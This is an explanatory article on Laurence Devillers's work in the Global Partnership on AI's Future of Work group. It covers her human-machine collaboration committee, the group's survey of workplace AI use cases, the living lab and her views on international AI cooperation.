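# Laurence Devillers's work with the Global Partnership on AI

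## The Global Partnership on AI and Devillers's place in it

Laurence Devillers is a French computer scientist who studies speech and emotion in interactions between people and machines. From 2020 until at least late 2022, she was an expert in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI; in French, PMIA), an international body in which governments and specialists work together on the responsible use of AI. She belonged to its Future of Work group, which studied how AI affects workers and workplaces. She co-led the group's committee on human-machine collaboration, which means that people and machines do a task together and the machine adapts to the person.

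### Founding and purpose

Fourteen countries and the European Union, led by Canada and France, launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. The other countries were Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The idea dated back to a Franco-Canadian statement on AI from June 2018, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

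In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders of the Global Partnership on AI promised to support AI that respects human rights and democratic values as the OECD standard sets them out, and to close the gap between theory and practice. The standard has five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI systems, on matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. One recommendation is that governments secure a fair transition for workers as AI spreads, through training, support for people who lose their jobs, and talks with unions and employers. The Future of Work group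 later covered similar topics.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership and participation create no legally binding rights or obligations. Ministries, companies and unions could therefore decide how far, if at all, to follow a recommendation from one of GPAI's groups. Under the same terms, the partnership concentrates on applying the OECD principles, leaves writing high-level norms to others, and does not cover national defence.

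A council of ministers had the final say on strategy and membership. A steering committee of government representatives and experts turned the council's directions into work plans. The experts, 100 to 150 people in 2021, worked in four groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat for the governments, and two centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. Inria, the French national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, ran the Paris centre, which supported two of the groups, including the Future of Work group.

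### How a report came about

Governments nominated most of the experts. The group reported in 2021 and 2022 that every GPAI member had nominated one or two people to it. From 2021, specialists could also nominate themselves. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), experts were appointed for three years, volunteered about six to eight hours a month, and did not represent a country or an employer. Devillers was already in the group in 2020, before GPAI admitted its first self-nominated experts, so a government must have nominated her, very probably France's, though she did not represent it.

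Under the 2022 rules, each working group proposed projects for the coming year, the steering committee assembled them into a plan, and government representatives approved the plan. The experts then carried out the projects and sent drafts to the governments and the steering committee for comment. At least three project leaders had to approve the final text. Ministers could welcome and discuss it, but only the group's experts were responsible for it. GPAI adopted this version of the rules in November 2022, at the Tokyo summit for which the group wrote the last report that lists Devillers, so it is only a rough guide to how the earlier reports were produced. The Paris centre helped throughout. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, which Harayama and Bauer wrote when they were the group's first co-chairs, describes the centre's support as logistical, technical and scientific.

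Each annual report opened with a notice about whose views it contained. In GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), the experts presented the text as their personal opinions, which did not necessarily match those of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or the member countries. The English notice attributed the report to the wrong group, one on the "Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI", probably a leftover from a template. The French edition, GPAI's *Groupe de travail sur l’avenir du travail* (2020), gave the group's correct name. The 2021 notice had the same meaning. The 2022 notice said the contents reflected "the opinions of the GPAI Experts involved", without the word "personal", and added a sentence stressing that GPAI and the OECD were separate entities.

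The experts did not sign individual passages, so the phrase "personal opinions" does not let a reader assign a given sentence to a given expert. Twenty-seven people backed the 2020 report as a whole, and a dedicated committee drew up each chapter. Devillers was one of five people on the committee for the chapter on human-machine collaboration and one of twelve for the chapter on AI systems in real workplaces. Her membership of a committee shows at most that she shared responsibility for its chapter, with a larger share where she was co-chair. It does not show that she drafted a particular sentence, or even that she agreed with all of them, so only what she wrote or said under her own name can safely be attributed to her.

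In its 2020 report, the group surveys the fear that AI will come to dominate workers and cites two of Devillers's publications, a 2017 work on the passivity that comes from trusting AI too much and a 2020 work on the loss of freedom of choice. Those two concerns can be linked to her, though she shares each citation with other authors and the wording is the group's.

### Devillers and her roles

Devillers came to the ethics of AI through speech technology. Sorbonne University's *Laurence Devillers* describes her 1992 thesis, which combined neural networks with statistical models to recognise speech, and her later work on spoken dialogue systems, including one for the French railways. In 2000 she began modelling emotion in the voice, and around 2016 she turned to what machines do with the emotions they detect. She worried that a device that calls its owner by name and professes love can also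 manipulate that person. She is a professor at Sorbonne University and does her research at LISN, a laboratory of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers* also lists social robots among her fields and notes that she heads a research chair on emotional interaction between humans and machines, and its ethics. The university's portrait gives her aim as to "lay the groundwork for good practice in AI", not to regulate it, which suited the Global Partnership because it had no power to regulate.

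In November 2020 she sat on three committees in the Future of Work group and was the only person on all three. She co-chaired the committee on human-machine collaboration with SeongWon Park, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly Futures Institute. The second committee collected use cases, each an account of one AI system in one workplace. The third was for a living lab, a place or website where people could try AI tools for work.

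The 2021 and 2022 editions of GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* still list Devillers and Park as leaders of their committee. Neither edition names the committees' ordinary members, so it is unclear whether she stayed on the other two. The description of her own committee is the same in both years, including a grammatical error. The reports show that she kept the title, but they are weak evidence of how much the committee did in those years. Other people led the projects that the co-chairs singled out for thanks.

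The group grew while she was in it, and its membership then changed a great deal:

| List | Experts | Background | Devillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 27, from 15 countries | No breakdown | Co-chair of one committee, member of two |
| November 2021 | 34 | 25 science, 7 industry, 1 government, 1 trade union | Co-leader of one committee |
| November 2022 | 36 | 24 science, 5 industry, 3 trade unions, 2 international organisations, 1 government, 1 civil society | Co-leader of one committee |
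| Last archived list | 25 | No breakdown | Absent |

Scientists like Devillers made up about three quarters of the group's 34 experts in 2021. Only one expert was a trade unionist, too few for a group whose subject was work, and the additions of 2022 partly corrected this.

One of those additions, Nicolas Blanc, was French. He was then national digital delegate of the CFE-CGC, a union for managers and professional staff, and joined Devillers and Yann Ferguson on the 2022 list. Ferguson, a sociologist from Toulouse, had been in the group from the start. He chaired the use-case committee and later led the continuing project that grew out of it. Because that project had its own publications, his work was more visible than Devillers's in the group's reports. Ministère du Travail's *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025), the programme for a French labour ministry event that February, still described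 him as a GPAI expert and as scientific director of LaborIA, a French research programme on AI at work.

Devillers is not on the last list of participants, which the OECD keeps with the group's 2024 projects in *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*. Blanc is listed for France, and Ferguson is listed separately as an external expert. The list gives no reason for Devillers's absence and no leaving date. Her biographies do not make clear whether or when she left. In 2022, Le Cercle des économistes' *Laurence Devillers* described her as a member of GPAI. The biography from CCNE, the French national ethics committee, also describes her as a member but gives no dates. The 2026 biography from Polytechnique Insights does not mention the partnership by name.

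Her departure was not unusual. Only 13 of the 36 experts from 2022, and 4 of the original 27, appear as participants on the last list. Park is also gone, and none of the seven people who led committees in 2022 is still a participant. A three-year appointment that began in 2020 would have ended in 2023, which could account for much of this turnover. But GPAI allowed reappointment, so the end of a term would not by itself explain why one person left and another stayed.

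### Merger with the OECD

GPAI lasted four years in the form Devillers knew. Its secretariat depended on a hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the arrangement by six months, according to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024). A small group of members then proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. In March 2024 the members' representatives chose the joint body, and the OECD announced it at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, with 44 countries taking part (OECD, 2024).

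The merger combined GPAI's pool of experts and the OECD's own AI network into a single community, whose reports can carry the GPAI name only after the Plenary, a body of all the member countries, has approved them. The reports from Devillers's time never went through that step. In a further notice on its archive of the Future of Work group's reports, the OECD now says that members did not approve them and that readers should not take them as the members' position. The 2020 to 2022 reports are therefore not the policy of the OECD or of the governments that nominated the experts.

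Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, when ministers met in New Delhi, according to the co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026). OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts the membership at 46 countries plus the European Union and the expert community at more than 500 people. The Paris centre still operates alongside those in Montreal and Tokyo, and helps test and scale up projects. New members must adhere to the 2019 OECD standard and pay €20,000 a year.

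## The committee on human-machine collaboration

The committee that Devillers led with SeongWon Park took its subject from the Future of Work group's first programme, in which Harayama and Bauer listed human-machine collaboration as one of several topics the group might take up in the medium term. They paired it with co-evolution, the way people and the machines they work with change each other's behaviour over time. By November 2020 the committee had written three pages for the group's first annual report. These pages are closer to Devillers's own research than anything else the group wrote. They contain definitions, questions and a method for a study that the committee planned to start in 2021, but no findings.

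### Four types of collaboration

The committee drew on the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, to distinguish four ways people and robots work together. This report adds the examples below because GPAI defines the types without giving any.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Co-existence | Person and robot work alongside each other but share no workspace | A robot stacks boxes in a marked area while a worker packs nearby |
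| Sequential collaboration | They share a workspace but do not work on the same part at the same time | A robot drills a panel and draws back, then a worker fits the bolts |
| Co-operation | They work on the same part at the same time, both moving or talking, and the machine can adapt to the person | A robot holds a heavy door at the height that suits the worker who is attaching it |
| Responsive collaboration | The machine responds in real time to the person's movements or speech, and can adapt | A robot arm slows down and changes course as a worker reaches across it |

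The committee limited itself to co-operation and responsive collaboration. It considered the other two types familiar and these two "just emerging". The emerging types also suit the committee's interest in co-evolution, because a robot that keeps to its own area has little need to react to the person next to it.

It then added chatbots, avatars and on-screen characters with a face. The committee cared that the machine communicates in human language, whether or not it has a body. The federation's publication was about industrial robots, so the committee itself probably added the references to conversation. The change brought office work into the study and suited Devillers, who works on speech and emotion. But the definitions still read as if written for factories, and it is hard to say what "the same part" would be for a person and a chatbot.

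Some chatbots already in use would not have qualified. In 2020 a designer told the group about one that answered employees' questions on holidays and pay. The designer's team had written every answer in advance, because the client feared a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and sexist remarks from its users. Such a chatbot recognises different wordings of a question but hardly adapts to the person.

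GPAI's *AI observatory at the workplace* (2021) describes a yoghurt factory whose laboratory uses a cobot, a robot built to work beside people, to fetch, scan and prepare samples for testing. Its makers designed it to move among the staff, but the safety certification it needed did not take that ability into account, and nobody could settle who would be liable for an accident. The factory therefore keeps it in a separate area, unfenced and in full view, where it co-exists with the staff instead of co-operating with them as intended. The case supports the committee's view that close collaboration was still rare, and suggests that liability limited it as much as technology did.

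### When a worker stops

The committee asked five questions about people and robots who share a workspace. Four are about physical safety:

- how to protect workers' health and safety;
- what standards should apply to operating, maintaining and interacting with robots;
- how to assess the risks of a workplace with robots in advance;
- what backup protection people need while they repair one.

The committee cited here a 2015 blog post from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. These questions have little bearing on chatbots, which have no moving parts that could injure someone.

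The fifth question, on co-evolution, applies to both. If a worker stops, a robot could take the pause as irrational and ask the worker to carry on. The committee asked whether people could simply turn the robot off, or whether they could program it to interpret human behaviour flexibly, but it did not choose between the two.

The committee cited *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two books by Devillers, but did not give page numbers or indicate which idea came from which author. The link to Russell is fairly clear, since he argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may have information that it lacks. On this view, the committee's two answers are connected, because a machine that interprets people flexibly would also let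 them turn it off.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters. A robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that a worker is idling and a 10 per cent chance that the worker is hurt. Pressing the worker to continue gains the company one minute of work if the worker is idling, but does harm equivalent to 60 lost minutes if the worker is hurt. The expected result of pressing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 60, a loss of 5.1 minutes, so the robot should leave the worker alone even though they are probably idling. A robot that treated idling as certain would count only the one-minute gain and press the worker to continue.

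The committee gave no evidence for its scenario's premise that robots are "likely to be more rational than humans". Whether that is true depends on the goal. GPAI reports on a textile manufacturer that considered a voice assistant so that its technicians could record data at their machines instead of walking to a separate room to type it in. The factory floor is noisy, and the room gives the technicians a chance to rest their ears and talk. A system given only the output figures would have wrongly classified their behaviour as irrational.

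Both answers also have drawbacks that the committee did not discuss. An off switch protects only workers who dare to use it. One large industrial group had its managers act out a related problem, in which an employee wrongly overrules a system known for false alarms. The scenario raises the question of whether the manager should punish the employee, and whether anyone would show initiative afterwards. Flexible interpretation may require a form of surveillance, because a machine may need data on a worker's voice, face or health to tell exhaustion from boredom. The committee's text does not mention this problem, although Devillers's research on detecting emotion in the voice is directly relevant to it.

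A third answer, found in the group's own interviews, is to agree beforehand on what the machine may require of workers. GPAI reports that a voice system at a food company directed the warehouse workers who collect goods for orders. Management planned it for two years without the works council, which represents staff. The council then forced its way into the talks and, within three months, obtained a redesign that dropped some planned functions so that workers rather than the machine set the pace. Such an agreement deals with the pause without requiring a cleverer robot, but it depends on a staff body with enough legal power to insist on it.

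### The dominated worker

The fear behind the fifth question also appears in the 2020 report's chapter on AI in real workplaces. The group used a scheme by Yann Ferguson to sort predictions about AI and work into types of worker. It said there were five types but listed six, including the replaced, the augmented and the dominated worker. The dominated worker keeps the job but loses control over it, under what the group called an "algocracy", or rule by algorithm.

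According to the group, this can happen in several ways. Employers may organise work ever more tightly. Workers may trust a system so much that they become passive, or obey it because they fear mistakes and punishment. They may also lose their freedom to choose, or the expertise they would need to manage without the system. A worker who fears punishment will not press the committee's off switch.

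On passivity and free choice, the group cited two books by Devillers, *Des robots et des hommes* ("Of Robots and People", 2017) and *Les robots émotionnels* ("Emotional Robots", 2020). Both are general books about robots and society, not studies of workplaces. The first contrasts myths about robots with the reality. The second is about machines that detect and imitate emotion, in areas such as health care and surveillance. The group did not summarise her arguments, but they would easily carry over to work. People who trust a machine stop checking it. A machine that responds to their feelings can steer their choices without giving an order, which is close to her worry about devices that profess love.

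The group named the three remedies it found most often in the literature: keeping people involved in decisions, providing training, and building ethical requirements such as explainability into the design. It also wanted workers to take part in introducing the systems.

The 2021 interviews gave some support to the worry about passivity. GPAI concluded from them that very easy-to-use systems can make people passive and docile, and recommended that systems continue to require some mental effort. Its example was an application that helps family doctors spot skin cancer. The doctor takes a photo and receives a green, orange or red rating, with the reasons for it and the margin of error. A doctor who disagrees can record a different diagnosis, which goes to a specialist along with the rating. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is the designer's description, not a test of whether doctors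 stay more alert.

Workers may also refuse to be dominated. GPAI describes an aircraft company that wanted to simplify the fitting of a door, a delicate job in which a skilled operator makes about ten adjustments. A tablet application would show the operator which part to move and reduce the adjustments to two, so that managers could give the job to anyone. One user complained that the person became "the hand" of the application. The operators had helped to design it until they saw where it was leading. During the trial they worked mostly on paper and used the tablet only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. They were actively resisting, though a trial is easier to resist than a system in regular use.

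### Four possible futures

The committee's main product was going to be a set of scenarios. The method has three steps:

1. Choose two uncertainties that will shape the future.
2. Give each one two opposite outcomes.
3. Combine them into four futures and describe each.

The committee explained this with an example based on a Dutch study of the Netherlands in 2040. In the example, cities may be concentrated or scattered and the job market may favour specialists or generalists, which makes four combinations. For human-machine collaboration, the committee proposed two other pairs of alternatives, with machines either replacing or augmenting people, and people becoming either creative or dependent.

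It never filled in the four futures. For a warehouse worker who collects goods for orders, they could look like this (an illustration that is not in the 2020 report):

| | Creativity | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement** | Robots collect the goods. A few former workers redesign the warehouse and solve the cases that defeat the robots. | Robots collect most of the goods. The few remaining workers follow instructions and are helpless when the system fails. |
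| **Augmentation** | Workers keep their jobs and use the system's data to plan their own routes and improve the layout. | Workers keep their jobs and work faster, but forget where things are because a voice tells them. |

The food company's warehouse came close to a case in which machines replace some workers and make the rest dependent on them. The person interviewed there reported a 25 per cent job cut and said workers were losing their arithmetic skills and their knowledge of the products.

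A grid like this makes people think about futures they would rather ignore, and about what would move a workplace from one square to another. It does not show how likely each future is, so the committee promised too much when it wrote of forecasting. The committee also called the four futures "exclusive", which is doubtful given what happened at the yoghurt factory. After the cobot arrived, the factory dismissed nobody, and its experienced operators moved from handling samples to analysing results. But it stopped taking on temporary workers, because they no longer had the skills for the redefined job. The cobot therefore augmented one group and replaced another, a difference that scenarios for a whole workplace can hide unless they describe each group separately.

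### What came of the plan

The committee intended to finish reviewing cases by the end of 2020 and begin the scenarios in 2021, perhaps with an online survey of GPAI's members. The pairs it proposed reappeared in 2021, but as a question in the group's interviews about cobots and chatbots, with autonomy or obedience added as a third pair.

Ferguson (2022), in *AI Observation Platform Report*, quotes one reply that uses these terms. The interviewee, whose company used AI to analyse videos and help professionals present their skills, chose "augmentation" and said the aim was to increase workers' skills and creativity. This is the favourable side of both original pairs, but it describes an aim rather than a result. Ferguson warns that most of the interviews were with designers, who tend to show their work in a good light.

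The group does not appear to have published the scenarios. In 2021 it had two projects, the collection of use cases and a set of principles for fair work. It added the living lab in 2022, and GPAI lists two further proposals for 2023, on education and on software design. None of these is a scenario study, and the OECD archive of the group's reports from 2020 to 2024 contains none either. The archive covers only the group's own reports, so Devillers or Park could have published scenarios elsewhere.

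The plan to study co-evolution also made little progress. In 2021 the group expected the living lab to host the committee's evaluation of how people and machines change each other. *AI Living Lab Report* (Bessariya, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) describes the prototype website that the lab's team built in the first year, with a chatbot, discussion rooms and live video from laboratories. Devillers was one of the project's advisers. The team planned to judge the site by its range of tools, the number of laboratories and use cases on it, and its daily visitors. These figures cannot show co-evolution, because researchers would have to follow the same workers and the same machine for months and record how each changed.

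How the group organised its work probably explains much of this. In 2021 its experts followed guidance from GPAI's steering committee and concentrated on two projects. The committee on human-machine collaboration had no project of its own and contributed questions to the interviews instead.

According to the OECD archive, the group began focusing on generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) in 2023 because these systems created uncertainty about jobs. Conversational machines that adapt to the person, which the committee had described as just emerging three years earlier, had become one of the group's main concerns.

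## The catalogue of AI in workplaces and the living lab

Yann Ferguson's committee, which included Devillers, began a survey in 2020, and her own committee contributed questions to its interviews. The group wanted a catalogue of use cases from many countries that its other committees could use as evidence. It later planned to put the catalogue online in a living lab so that people outside GPAI could also consult it.

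### How the survey worked

The questionnaire has five dimensions:

- why the organisation introduced the system;
- whether workers and their representatives helped to define, design and develop it;
- what part human-machine interaction (HMI) played;
- how the designers dealt with ethics;
- how the system affected jobs, work and the organisation.

In 2020 people could fill in the questionnaire alone or go through it with an expert, and they remained anonymous. GPAI asked them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, because it counted this as information. For example, a manager not knowing whether a union took part is informative about the project.

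The experts found cases through their own contacts and aimed for variety rather than a representative sample. After two months they had 53 cases from eight countries. Most of the cases came from directors, managers and designers, and most respondents were men. Western Europe supplied 54 per cent of the first year's cases and North America 20 per cent. Almost all the others came from Asia, and none came from Africa or South America.

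### Advice, jobs and unions

Most of the systems in the first catalogue helped people make decisions. One identified pregnancies that were likely to end in premature birth, so that health staff could step in. Others made a familiar task easier. In one factory, workers who had difficulty writing could record quality checks by voice.

Respondents stressed that a person always makes the final decision. GPAI attributed this more to technology than to ethics, since the systems produce probabilities from limited data and someone who knows the context has to correct them. It concluded that the value of AI at work comes from trusting people rather than controlling them. The evidence does not support such a broad claim. The survey did not measure how often people overruled a system, so some workers may have accepted every recommendation and decided very little themselves.

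Only one case presented job cuts as a short-term aim, but this is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because managers and designers have good reasons not to describe their projects that way. Some of the other cases affected employment less directly. An insurance company whose calls had risen sharply used AI to forecast them, so that it could maintain its service without adding staff. A designer who worked for public administrations said that many of them cannot dismiss employees, so they move people from back offices to public counters and do not hire.

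Workers took part in designing the systems, mostly because designers needed their expertise to train the software. Unions and other staff representatives rarely took part, and most designers could not say whether these representatives had given any guidance. Clients had asked one designer how to run a project "while limiting social risks". The designer of the yoghurt factory's cobot attended meetings with staff representatives, but brought students along to make the presentations seem less suspicious.

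Respondents nearly always said that AI had improved working conditions. A system that screens for diabetic eye disease, for example, halved the number of images human graders had to read. But a technology company that used AI to find pirated content reported a serious risk. When the model performed badly, the company's staff and contractors had to look at more graphic material, which harmed their mental health and made them more likely to leave. Contractors also had fewer chances than employees to report problems.

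### The warehouse order pickers

The most critical account in the 2020 report is of the food company's warehouse, where a voice system directs the workers who collect goods for orders. GPAI spreads this account over several quotations in different parts of the text. Their labels are almost identical (a small or medium-sized food company, audio processing, higher productivity for pickers), so they appear to describe one case, though a reader could mistake them for several.

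The works council won its redesign after two years of exclusion and three months of talks. During the planning, management considered what data the system needed but not how it would affect employees, and nobody carried out an impact assessment. The council had to use its legal rights to force negotiations, and there was no collective agreement to guide them. The respondent cited the Works Constitution Act, which suggests that the company was German.

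The respondent did not say whether the 25 per cent job cut applied to the pickers or the whole workforce. The work became physically easier but more monotonous and lonelier. The system could speak every language needed and contained information about the products, processes and calculations, so new workers needed only brief training and the company had no reason to develop anyone's skills. The respondent called the result "the dumbing down of the workers".

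The works council won control over the pace of work, but no protection for jobs or skills appears in the account. This may be because the council joined after two years of planning, when it was easier to remove functions than to rethink the system's purpose. GPAI used the redesign as an example of better working conditions and the loss of skills as an example of harm. Both descriptions are fair, but readers have to put the quotations together to see that the same workers experienced both.

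The case is still one person's account. The respondent's job is unknown, though the blunt tone suggests someone close to the staff. The case is valuable because, unlike most of the others, it was described by someone with no interest in promoting the system.

### New questions on human-machine interaction

In 2020 the questionnaire's only question on human-machine interaction was whether such interaction was "intended" and in what respect. Someone who had never heard the term could hardly have answered, and GPAI admitted a year later that this part of the questionnaire lacked precision.

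The group had decided to revise one theme a year, so that answers from different years would remain comparable, and it began with this one. The 2021 version asks whether people currently use such technology in their work, followed by ten optional questions. They cover:

- the type of machine (for example a chatbot, social robot or cobot), or the company's plans if it has none yet;
- the form of contact, such as speech, writing, gesture or touch;
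- whether the machine is useful, and how much working time people spend with it;
- whether it brings autonomy or obedience, replacement or augmentation, creativity or dependency;
- whether workers can report its errors to management;
- whether it helps with decisions;
- whether people like using it;
- how much risk they expect from it;
- which values matter most in working with it, such as trust, transparency or fun.

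This change to the survey is the closest to the remit of Devillers's committee. GPAI assigned the topic to the committee but did not name who wrote the questions, so the wording cannot be credited to Devillers.

The new version is much better because its questions cover things a worker can observe, but it still has faults. The answers on working time start at 25 per cent, which leaves no suitable choice for a doctor who uses a diagnostic application for a few minutes a day. The question on risk offers four levels, from none to high, without defining the kind of risk. The largest problem was that questions about whether people enjoy working with a machine are meant for its users, and the survey reached very few of them.

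### Successful trials that went no further

In 2021, the group also switched from self-completed questionnaires to interviews lasting about an hour and a quarter, because the questionnaires had produced many answers but often poor ones. Five doctoral students, called GPAI Junior Investigators, conducted the interviews. Each was supposed to complete eight in the respondent's own language and translate them into English, which would have made 40 in total, but GPAI counts 30.

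Most of the systems were proofs of concept, trials that an organisation runs before deciding on regular use. Most met their targets, but the vast majority never went into regular use. Project leaders had deliberately chosen tasks that nobody would mind losing, such as detecting graffiti on trains or watching elephants in a zoo, which makes the success rate less impressive. Such trials show that the software works, but give little idea of how workers would react if it took over a part of the job that they value.

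The pandemic ended some projects, and a few trials failed. One organisation looked for early signs of dissatisfaction in residents' messages but found too little to justify the cost, and the manager wondered whether there had been anything to find.

The other cases are more instructive, because the software worked and the organisation did not adapt to it. GPAI describes an application for analysing incidents at industrial sites. It compared measurements with experts' written comments and performed very well, but the staff rarely used it because it added another screen to the several they already had to watch. In another case, when a personnel department's chatbot could not answer a question, it passed the question to an employee, who wrote the missing answer. The first employee to do this was interested in the project, but the successor was not and gradually stopped, so the chatbot got worse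 and the company shut it down.

The chatbot's failure is also an example of co-evolution, which Devillers's committee had wanted to study. The chatbot depended on a person's interest, and as it declined, people had less reason to use it. An interview afterwards can establish what happened, but not when the decline became irreversible.

GPAI recommended that organisations judge trials on performance and also on whether the system fits the way people work, who is responsible for its mistakes, and which habits it would destroy. The cases support this recommendation well. The recommendation on independent ethics committees has weaker support. Its example is a video surveillance company whose committee includes residents and elected representatives and can block new projects, but the company set up the committee itself.

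The warning that easy systems can make workers passive is also open to question. In Ferguson's 2022 report, the students praise a search engine for nuclear safety inspectors that needs no training or instructions, and they count this ease of use as a sign of inclusiveness. Inspectors use it during an emergency to find every site with the same faulty equipment. Extra mental effort would hinder them, but it may help a doctor judging a skin lesion. The right amount of effort probably depends on whether the system retrieves facts or offers a judgement.

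### Gaps and conflicting totals

In 2021 the group asked its students to find more end users, but they could interview only a few. According to GPAI, this was because companies try out new systems on enthusiasts, whose opinions tend to match management's, and because project managers control what outsiders hear. Cases still came from the experts' contacts, with no plan for which industries or types of system to cover. The catalogue can therefore show that something happens, such as a good system going unused, but not how often.

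The group was sometimes too confident about this, as when it wrote in 2021 that collection by GPAI "ensures it will be neutral and trustworthy". Ferguson's later warning that designers may give flattering accounts applied especially when the interviewer came from GPAI. On this view, GPAI's name may have made the answers less candid.

Even the size of the catalogue is uncertain:

| Report | Number of cases |
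|---|---|
| GPAI, annual report, November 2020 | 53 |
| GPAI, annual report, November 2021 | From 54 to 84 |
| GPAI, survey report, November 2021 | From 80 to 110 |
| GPAI, annual report, November 2022 | From 110 to almost 140 |
| Ferguson, survey report, November 2022 | More than 130 |

Both 2021 reports add 30 cases, which matches the number of student interviews, but they start from different numbers. The survey report is also inconsistent, since it gives 54 interviews for 2020 as well. Neither report explains the other 26 cases, which may have arrived too late for the first analysis. The group used the higher figure from then on, but the lower one has better support because it follows from the 53 cases reported in 2020.

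In 2022 nine Japanese students added 12 cases, and the rest of that year's increase came from Germany and France. The group had hoped for about 20 students from several new countries.

One Japanese case shows why the catalogue needs analysis as well as more entries. A child protection office used a system that gave each case a risk score. The students praised the system for its transparency and for saving staff time. But the score is the percentage of similar past cases in which officials took the child into temporary protection, so it measures past decisions rather than the danger to the children. If officials had been too cautious or too slow, the score would reflect the same error.

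### The missing analysis and LaborIA

According to GPAI, in 2022 each committee analysed the cases from the first two years. An analysis by Devillers's committee would have shown what the new questions had produced, but Ferguson's report, published for the same summit, does not contain one. Devillers was one of the report's advisers, but Ferguson wrote it with contributions from Arisa Ema and Yuko Harayama, who had led the Japanese survey.

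The first group of students wrote short notes on human-machine interaction in five cases, which are the nearest thing to an analysis. A chatbot has a red button for reporting wrong answers. A system that predicts how many school meals to order shows canteen staff the main reasons for its estimate. These details are useful, but the notes don't cover working time or levels of risk. The students also looked for a company that had properly assessed the effects on its workers in advance, but found none to recommend.

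The survey had a more lasting link with the French programme LaborIA, as Inria and Ferguson were involved in both. In November 2021, France's labour minister, Élisabeth Borne, and the head of Inria signed the agreement that created the programme. According to ActuIA, its task was to understand how AI affects work, jobs, skills and relations between employers and staff, and to use the results to improve business practice and public policy. LaborIA could study AI at work in France more closely than the group's volunteers, who could only sample it across many countries.

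The group worked with LaborIA during 2022, and Ferguson brought LaborIA's perspective into one of the three studies in the 2023 survey. Students in Japan and Mexico contributed the other two. GPAI kept the same questionnaire, but in Mexico it surveyed gig workers, who are paid by the task and often take instructions from an app. This brought the survey closer to people who live with the effects of AI.

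The student communities continued after the group's original programme ended. The GPAI Future of Work Japan team published its 2024 survey in May 2025. An Indian community joined in February 2026, according to CEMCA's *Mini Innovation Workshop Report* (2026), which describes a day of workshops at a summit in India. By then the emphasis had moved from collecting cases to training young people, though the group had always intended the interviews to do both.

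### The living lab

In 2020 Devillers was also one of four members of the committee on the living lab, under the Indian engineer Uday Desai. The committee wanted others to learn from the failures as well as the successes of companies already experimenting with AI. It considered a website with videos and interviews from workplaces around the world, and a physical laboratory with robots, cameras and sensors. By November the members had exchanged ideas by email but built nothing. They chose to start with the website because they lacked the money and space for a laboratory.

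GPAI suggested that software in the physical version could track how people moved between tasks on their computers. Researchers would need such data to study how people adapt to AI, but an employer could use the same software to monitor staff. The committee did not discuss this problem, and the plan did not include any rules on consent or on who could see the data.

The group planned the virtual lab in three stages: a website in 2022, interactive tools by mid-2023, and a space for joint projects in the second half of 2023. Students in India and France built the first version, the Mini Living Lab, from open-source components for the Tokyo summit in November 2022. The University of Tokyo (2022) records a side event at the summit where students from Europe, India and Japan compared their experiences, but the event was about the interviews, not the website.

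Bessariya and colleagues describe an idea for connecting the group's three projects. The lab would open the catalogue to the public, and people could then compare its cases with the group's ten principles for fair work. Mark Graham, a geographer at Oxford, led the work on the principles, which drew on 21 interviews and a survey of 117 people and organisations.

The order pickers' case shows how such a comparison could work. One principle is that workers should have a stronger collective voice, which the company ignored for two years and then had to accept. Another is that jobs should have a future, and the company failed to provide such jobs if the account of lost skills is accurate. Visitors could discuss whether earlier negotiations would have saved those skills.

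This depended on an online version of the catalogue, which the group had not built. GPAI says it postponed the prototype because creating the student communities had taken so much effort. The lab was therefore ready for visitors before its main collection was available. The group proposed to build the online catalogue in 2023 and place it inside the lab, but that year it decided to reconsider its platform projects.

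## Her views on international cooperation on AI

Devillers appears to have said very little in public about GPAI. Her fullest recent statement on cooperation between countries is a DirectIndustry interview, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (18 November 2025), which covers AI summits, European law and technical standards, but not the partnership. Her views are mostly about Europe. She wants European countries to develop AI together, set common rules for it and test it independently, and she wants schools to teach people how it works.

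### Summits and a "COP for robotics"

Some years before that interview, Devillers had called for a "COP for robotics", after the conferences where governments that have joined a treaty negotiate their next steps, as they do each year on the climate. The interviewer asked whether the growing number of AI summits, including the one in Paris in February 2025, was a step in the right direction. She said yes but did not discuss what the Paris summit had achieved. The interviewer then said that people expected little from a Franco-German summit in Berlin. "Dialogue is always better," she replied, and pointed to Airbus, the aircraft maker that France built with Germany.

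GPAI also took inspiration from climate policy, but its model was the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research for governments. Malik Ghallab, a researcher who co-organised the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, agreed with this in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*. The forum brought nearly 450 people from 24 countries to Paris in October 2019, and he expected its recommendations to become the first agenda of GPAI's working groups. The IPCC reports evidence, whereas governments negotiate commitments at a COP, so if Devillers meant her comparison literally, she wanted something stronger than the body she advised.

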